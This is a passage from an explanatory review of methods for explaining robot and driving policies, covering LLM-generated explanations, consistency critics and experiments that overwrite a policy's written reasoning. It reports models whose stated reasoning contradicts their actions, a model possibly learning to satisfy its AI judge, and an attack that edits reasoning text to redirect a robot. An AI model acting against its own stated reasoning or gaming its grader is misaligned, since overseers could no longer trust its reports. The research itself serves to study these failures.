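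The edit's effects on other tasks raise a further doubt. It increased successes at picking up a pair of glasses from 22 to 44 out of 64, although that task doesn't involve putting two objects in a bowl. It also helped the robot put a cube to the left of a bowl but not to the right. Either the misreading is broader than diagnosed, or the edit also changes something else.

A diagnosis can also be right about one bad decision even if correcting that decision doesn't improve the result. In a three-cube stacking task, the policy sometimes closed its gripper on empty air above the first two cubes. An edit reduced these mistakes from 73 to 5 in 32 practice trials. In new trials, successes rose only from 35 to 39 out of 64 because the robot still could not place the third cube precisely. Chance could easily explain that difference.

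Being able to read information from a network does not show that the network acts on it. In the same policy, Abbas and Seraj found an internal direction that tracked whether the instruction mentioned the cube or the banana as the object for the bowl, but shifting the activations along it prevented none of the 21 early releases. In another task, the vision-language part clearly distinguished a yellow block from a similar-looking puzzle cube, but the part that produces movements hardly used the difference.

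A stricter test of the diagnosis would use it to predict a failure that was not used to build the edit. If the policy connects the bowl only with the object named last, it should fail to put the banana in the bowl when told to put the banana and then the cube there. A fault in how it holds cubes would not cause this failure.

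## Explanations in words from language models and robot policies

A language model can explain a robot's action in the kind of sentence most people would want, such as "I went left because there was more room there." It can describe another system's policy from outside, using data about how that policy behaves, or it can be part of the policy and write its reasons before each action, as in some vision-language-action models. A description from outside comes too late to affect the robot's command, while reasons written before the action can affect it, although the design doesn't guarantee that they will.

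### A language model that explains another policy

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* first distills the policy into a decision tree. To explain an action, the software follows the tree's path for the current state, turns each test on the path into a short statement such as "room (2, 2) contains rubble", and gives the list to a language model. The prompt also contains the rules of the environment, a description of what the list means and three example explanations by a human expert. The method needs only the actions the policy takes in given states, not its weights.

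The main test was a simulated search for disaster victims in a grid of 20 rooms. A medic can rescue victims, and an engineer can clear rubble that may be hiding them. The agents followed one of three behaviours. Under Search they explored every room first, under Rescue they dealt with rubble and victims as they found them, and under Fixed they followed a set route and ignored both. Two smaller tests used Pacman and BabyAI, a grid world in which the agent has to reach a red ball. The researchers wrote the agents' behaviours by hand, so they knew the true reason for every action and could easily spot errors in the explanations. However, the tests don't show how well the method explains a trained network.

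The researchers compared the method with two simpler prompts. One replaced the path with recorded examples of the agent's states and actions, and the other gave no information about the agent's behaviour beyond the current state and action. An expert then checked by hand whether GPT-4's explanations named the right strategy. The table includes ambiguous moments, in which Search and Rescue lead to the same move now but to different moves next:

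| Agent's behaviour | Prompt with the tree's path | Prompt with recorded examples | Prompt with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue, ambiguous moments | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Search, ambiguous moments | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed | 80% | 5% | 0% |

Without the path, GPT-4 nearly always described the agent as a rescuer, because that is what an agent in a disaster zone would normally be. The 70% in the last column is therefore not evidence that GPT-4 understood the agent. Adding the path corrected this bias, although each figure for the ambiguous moments comes from only 20 explanations. The path helped less with identifying the agent's destination, which the explanations stated correctly in only 35% of the ambiguous Search moments.

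GPT-4o also ranked explanations from four language models against the known reasons. Explanations based on the path usually ranked first. One exception was Pacman with GPT-4, where explanations from the prompt with neither path nor examples ranked first on correctness in 40% of cases, compared with 32% for those based on the path.

Explanations based on the path also contained far fewer false statements. Giving GPT-4 recorded examples of behaviour sometimes led to more false statements than giving it no behavioural data, apparently because it made fewer assumptions when it had less information.

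### What readers made of the explanations

Twenty-nine people, mostly university students, watched an agent move and predicted its next action. They did significantly better with explanations based on the path than with explanations based on recorded examples, the bare list of conditions from the path, or no explanation. The odds of a correct prediction were 4 to 18 times as high, although the paper's main text and appendix assign these ratios to different comparisons. The study found no significant difference between explanations based on the path and explanations by a human expert.

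The bare list described the tree's calculation more exactly, but people made better predictions from the language model's prose. Part of the benefit therefore came from what the language model added, such as a purpose, but these additions can also be wrong.

Readers' judgements of which explanations contained false statements had no significant relation to which ones did. Readers also showed no clear preference for explanations based on the path over those based on recorded examples. In interviews, some recognised that an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but liked it as much or more, because it would have been reasonable for some other agent.

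### Four sources of error

The first possible source of error is the tree. Its action matched the agent's in 83% to 100% of states in search and rescue, 78% in Pacman and 75% in BabyAI. The software gives no explanation when the two disagree, which avoids some false explanations but leaves a quarter of BabyAI's states unexplained. When they agree, the tree may still have tested features that don't affect the policy's choice. The prompt nevertheless describes the features on the path as ones the agent "chooses to look at".

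The path is also a poor summary of what mattered to the decision. In one example prompt, the engineer moves east from room (0, 2), and the path lists 32 conditions. Thirteen of these only state that the engineer is not in a particular room. A tree needs such tests to locate the engineer, but they are not reasons for moving east.

Someone has to choose among these conditions, and that choice can introduce another error. The expert's model answer is that the engineer moved east because room (2, 2) contains rubble and the engineer probably wants to remove it. This answer uses one of the 32 conditions and adds a purpose that none of them contains. It also leaves out the rubble in room (3, 4), which is on the path too. Deleting the rubble in room (2, 2) and rerunning the original policy would test the answer.

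The language model's general knowledge is the hardest source to control. The researchers had to state in the prompt that rubble doesn't block movement and that higher row numbers lie further south, because GPT-4 otherwise got both backwards. For a lidar robot, a language model might turn "something is 0.8 m ahead, and the robot slowed down" into "The robot slowed down to let a person pass." Many robots do slow down for people, but this one can't tell a person from a post using its 17 inputs.

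The paper says that its explanations may not match the policy's actual decision process, and argues that they only need to be faithful enough for their purpose. According to the paper, the method should also work better for statements such as "the robot went to the kitchen" than for explaining individual speed commands. Such explanations would help a visitor more than an engineer who wants to know why the robot clipped a door frame.

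### Summaries of a whole policy

A language model can also describe a policy's general habits. *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents* (Admoni, 2026) outlines doctoral research on such summaries, building on *From Actions to Words* (2025). The software turns records of an agent's experience into structured text, which a language model summarises in stages because a long record is too much to summarise at once. The software then combines several candidate summaries into one to reduce random variation. Admoni reports that the final summaries closely match experts' written analyses and that users strongly prefer them to selected clips of the agent's behaviour.

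Combining candidates helps only if their errors differ. If every candidate describes a searching agent as a rescuer, the combined summary will too. Experts who watch the same records can make the same mistake. For example, the invented robot turned towards its goal, but a summary could correctly describe it as always turning away from obstacles in training, and the experts would probably agree.

Admoni recognises that fluent summaries are hard to check, and the second half of the research is about measuring faithfulness. It compares an attribution for a language model's decision with an attribution for the model's explanation. The score would be low if, for example, a defendant's age had a large influence on the decision but little on the explanation. By this measure, faithfulness was largely unrelated to accuracy on the task, and further training improved faithfulness without making the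 decisions worse. The score can be no more reliable than the attributions behind it, and this part of the research concerns decisions by language models, so it doesn't yet show whether a summary of a robot is faithful.

### When a robot writes its reasons first

Some vision-language-action models write a few sentences about the scene and their next move, then produce the movement from both the sentences and the camera image. Suppose such a robot approaches a chair with free floor on both sides, but more on the left. It writes "There is more room on the left, so go left of the chair" and passes on the left. The text may have guided the movement. The part of the network that produces movements may also have picked the wider side from the image alone. Two hypothetical robots show the difference:

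| Wider side in the image | Text | Robot that follows its text | Robot that ignores its text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | "Go left" | Left | Left |
| Right | "Go right" | Right | Right |
| Left | "Go right", written by an experimenter | Right | Left |

In ordinary use, each robot's text always matches its movement because both depend on the same image, so even a thousand matching trips would not show that either robot acts on its text. The test in the last row shows whether a robot does, because the experimenter changes the text and leaves the image alone. A fair test needs enough room on both sides, since a robot that normally follows its text might ignore an edit that would send it into a wall.

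Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, turn this idea into a definition for driving models. Their model writes three steps: a description of the scene (z₁), a justification for a move (z₂) and a short decision such as "lane keeping" or "turn right" (z₃). It then outputs a path a. The model is faithful if, for any step k and any replacement text z′ₖ,

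p(a | do(zₖ = z′ₖ), o, earlier steps) = E[p(a | z₃)]

The left side gives the probability of each path after an experimenter overwrites step k, with the observation o and the earlier steps unchanged. The term "do" marks the overwriting as an intervention. On the right, the model writes any remaining steps from the new text, E averages over what it might write, and the path depends only on the final decision. If the two sides are equal, the image can affect the path only through the text, so overwriting "lane keeping" with "turn right" must produce a right turn.

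Taken literally, the definition is too strict. "Turn right" does not specify where the kerb is, so a car that met the definition exactly would have to turn without using the image to find the road. A more practical definition would require the movement to follow the edited text in whatever the text specifies, such as the direction, and allow it to depend on the image for the rest.

### Five checks and a trained critic

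Overwriting text many times during training is impractical, so Foutter and colleagues use five consistency checks. The scene description must fit the image, the justification must fit the description, the decision must fit the justification, and the path must fit both the decision and the justification. Foutter and colleagues prove that a faithful model passes all five if the judge makes no mistakes, but they point out that an unfaithful model can pass too. For example, the robot that ignores its text would pass every check in the chair example.

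The proof also assumes that a description generated from an image fits that image. A car might describe a stopped van that isn't there and then brake because of that description. "I'm braking for the van" would faithfully report the cause, but it would fail the first check because it is inaccurate. The checks therefore measure a mixture of faithfulness and accuracy.

To produce training data, Foutter and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro label examples as consistent or inconsistent. On 100 examples, its labels agreed with the majority of four human annotators 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the check. They used the labels to train a smaller model called Pinocchio, which matched them with a balanced accuracy of 87%. A driving model then learned from about 100,000 situations. Its reward combined the accuracy of its path, Pinocchio's estimates of consistency and a bonus for using the right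 format. The researchers tested it on about 20,000 situations in Germany, after training it on American ones:

| Training | Passed the checks overall | Average path error |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human drivers only | 27.7% | 6.12 |
| Reward for an accurate path | 43.4% | 4.17 |
| Reward that also tests the reasoning by swapping in other text | 43.9% | 4.20 |
| Reward that also compares the reasoning with an expert's | 57.5% | 4.28 |
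| Reward that also includes Pinocchio's estimates | 61.4% | 4.32 |

Pinocchio made the text more consistent but increased the path error by about 4% compared with the accuracy reward alone. Gemini both supplied the labels for Pinocchio and judged the final results, so the model may partly have learned to produce what Gemini accepts. The scores also don't measure whether the text influenced the path. The reward based on swapped text, which comes closest to the interventional definition, barely improved the scores, but this would be true even if it had made the path depend more on the text.

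Foutter and colleagues also edited 66 street scenes to add a hazard, such as a fire or a falling cyclist. The Pinocchio-trained model gave an appropriate reason and a matching path in about five scenes (7.6%), compared with about three (4.6%) for Alpamayo 1.5, an openly available driving model. The difference is only about two scenes, although the paper describes it as a 1.6-fold improvement. In a scene with a cyclist, the model trained only for accurate paths wrote that it should slow down but planned to speed up. Alpamayo wrote that it would yield, but its path steered without slowing down.

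### Rewarding dependence, and the filler-text control

If we can't tell from consistency whether the text matters, one remedy is to reward a model when its action depends on the text. *Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) tried this on a task without a robot, in which an assistant follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent. The language model, Qwen3-8B, wrote its reasoning before giving its decision.

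When Mendi and Bent cut the model's reasoning off halfway, 27.7% of its decisions changed. Much of this effect came from breaking the usual format, so the result alone does not show that the model relied on the missing half. Replacing the reasoning with neutral filler text of the same length changed 40.3% of the decisions. Any disruption pushed the model towards speaking, and without reasoning it spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent.

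The filler made it possible to separate these effects. Keeping the first half of the real reasoning preserved 12.6 percentage points more of the original decisions than filler did, which is evidence that the content mattered.

The reward in the training experiment was

r = correct × (1 + 0.3 × dep)

Here "correct" is 1 for a right decision and 0 otherwise, and "dep" is 1 if completing the reasoning changes the decision compared with cutting it off. After training, the gap between filler and half the real reasoning was 8.0, 11.0 and 6.3 points in three runs, all below the 12.6 points before training. With a reward for correct decisions alone, the gap was 4.6, −7.0 and 11.0 points. The dependence reward therefore did not improve faithfulness by this measure. One likely reason is that the model could get the bonus if its decision depended on having some text in the usual place, whatever the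 content.

The runs with the accuracy reward also varied so much that a single run could have made either reward look better. The same caution applies to the comparison of driving models, because Foutter and colleagues judged consistency from only one trial per reward.

### Editing the reasoning of a robot arm

Other researchers have edited the reasoning of a robot policy directly. DeepThinkVLA controls a simulated arm and writes new reasoning before every ten movements. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, replaced the names of objects in its instruction, its reasoning or both. For instance, "turn on the stove" became "turn on the cream cheese box". They ran ten tasks that all take place in the same scene, with 600 attempts for each combination:

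| Instruction | Written reasoning | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The policy's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | The policy's own, with object names replaced | 76.5% |
| Wrong object names | The policy's own, based on the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong object names | Reasoning written for the correct instruction | 59.3% |

The last two rows are the strongest evidence that the arm acted on the written reasoning. The image was compatible with all ten tasks and the instruction was wrong, so only the reasoning identified the right goal. Supplying it improved success in every task, by 47.8 percentage points on average. Trinh and colleagues had predicted a larger effect, with success ending up 5 to 15 points below the normal rate, but it was 38 points below.

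In three other groups of tasks, replacing the object names in the reasoning reduced success by only 3 to 6 points. The goal was clearer from the scene in those tasks, so the policy relied less on the text.

Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, got a very different result from the same policy. They replaced its reasoning in 100 attempts at tasks with changed lighting, textures and distracting objects:

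| Reasoning supplied to the arm | Success | Gripper commands that changed |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's own | 86% | – |
| Corrected | 89% | 19.1% |
| Statements about what it is holding reversed | 87% | 26.7% |
| Object names changed | 87% | 25.8% |
| Intended actions reversed, such as "release" for "grasp" | 91% | 18.8% |
| Gibberish | 90% | 22.2% |
| None | 91% | 18.6% |

None of the differences in success is statistically significant, but the test could have missed effects of up to about ten points. The gibberish is a control, like the filler in the conversation task. It changed almost as many commands as the statements about what the gripper is holding did, so much of the 26.7% in the third row probably reflects disruption rather than a response to what the statements mean.

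Karnik and colleagues also compared the stated intentions with the gripper's movements. After the policy generated text about grasping or releasing something, the gripper moved accordingly in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9%, and moved less than 2 mm in the rest. The large share with little or no movement is weak evidence against the policy, because it may generate an intention to grasp while the arm is still moving toward the object. The opposite movements are stronger evidence. When the stated intention was to release, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened.

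The two studies disagree most clearly about object names. The choice of tasks may partly explain this, since names matter most when nothing in the scene identifies the goal. The studies also used different replacement names, and most of those inserted by Trinh and colleagues were for objects not in the scene. Together, the results suggest that this policy's text can influence which object the arm goes to but has little reliable effect on when the gripper opens or closes. In a single paragraph of that text, "I'm going to the stove" may therefore be a faithful explanation while "I'm releasing the bowl" is not.

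Other policies may weigh their inputs differently. Trinh and colleagues cite a test in which GraspVLA, another robot policy, was given instructions that didn't match its reasoning. The policy carried out the task in the reasoning in 94.2% of trials and never carried out the task in the instruction.

### Correcting a driving model's reasoning

Karnik and colleagues found better evidence that written reasoning affects the planned path in Alpamayo 1.5. In one scene, the car faced a yellow arrow for its left turn, but the model wrote that it would accelerate because the light for traffic going straight was green. When the researchers substituted reasoning that identified the arrow, the planned path slowed towards a stop.

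A second model estimates, while the policy is still writing, whether the finished reasoning will be correct. When the estimate is low, the software favours words that would raise it, without changing the policy's weights. This raised the share of correct reasoning from 75.9% to 90.0%, as judged by Claude Opus 5. In simulated drives on 300 difficult clips, the policy wrote more than twice as many statements about braking, and the total slowing after such statements nearly tripled.

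Collisions on those clips fell from 46 to 32. The researchers had picked the clips because the uncorrected car strayed more than 30 m from the recorded route, so some improvement on a second attempt could be luck. But choosing the best of four complete texts, which takes about as long to run, left collisions at 46, so luck is a less likely explanation. On the other 588 clips, where the driving was easier, collisions rose from 98 to 104, and the overall change from 144 to 136 was not statistically significant.

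Improving DeepThinkVLA's reasoning in the same way brought no such gain. The share of correct statements about what the arm was holding rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, but the success rate over 1,509 attempts went from 78.9% to 78.3%.

### The case for written reasoning

A person can correct a robot's written reasoning, which they cannot do with a list of important inputs. Trinh and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people's feedback was used to rewrite a robot's reasoning once per attempt, and success on the hardest tasks rose from 32% to 80%. A person who reads "go left of the chair" can also object before the robot moves, which is impossible when the explanation is given afterwards.

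The text can be useful even if the robot doesn't act on it. If a car's model outputs "slow down" but plans to speed up, either the text or the plan is wrong, and software can detect the contradiction and stop the car without knowing which. Designers can also make the action depend on the text. Karnik and colleagues mention a method called *Do What You Say*, which generates several candidate actions and selects those that follow the written plan. The text then affects the final choice, but it doesn't explain how the robot arrived at the plan.

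Some tasks may also require written reasoning. Trinh and colleagues describe an argument from research on language models that if a model can't solve a problem without writing out intermediate steps, the necessary work has to appear in the text. Mendi and Bent found a hint of this in the conversation task, where a probe could barely predict the decision from the network's activations until three quarters of the way through the reasoning, but predicted it almost perfectly at the end. Reasoning is more likely to be necessary when a robot has to work out which of several errands to do first than when it has to steer round a chair, which a small network with 17 inputs can do without any words.

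Reasoning in words has drawbacks too. Correcting Alpamayo's reasoning added about 81% to its computing time. In the conversation task, a version of the model trained to decide without reasoning made better decisions than the version that produced explanations. Editable text is also a security risk, because an attacker with access to the software between the reasoning and the action can change the text in the same way as a person correcting a mistake. Replacing the object names in the arm's reasoning required no change to the instruction, the camera image or the room.
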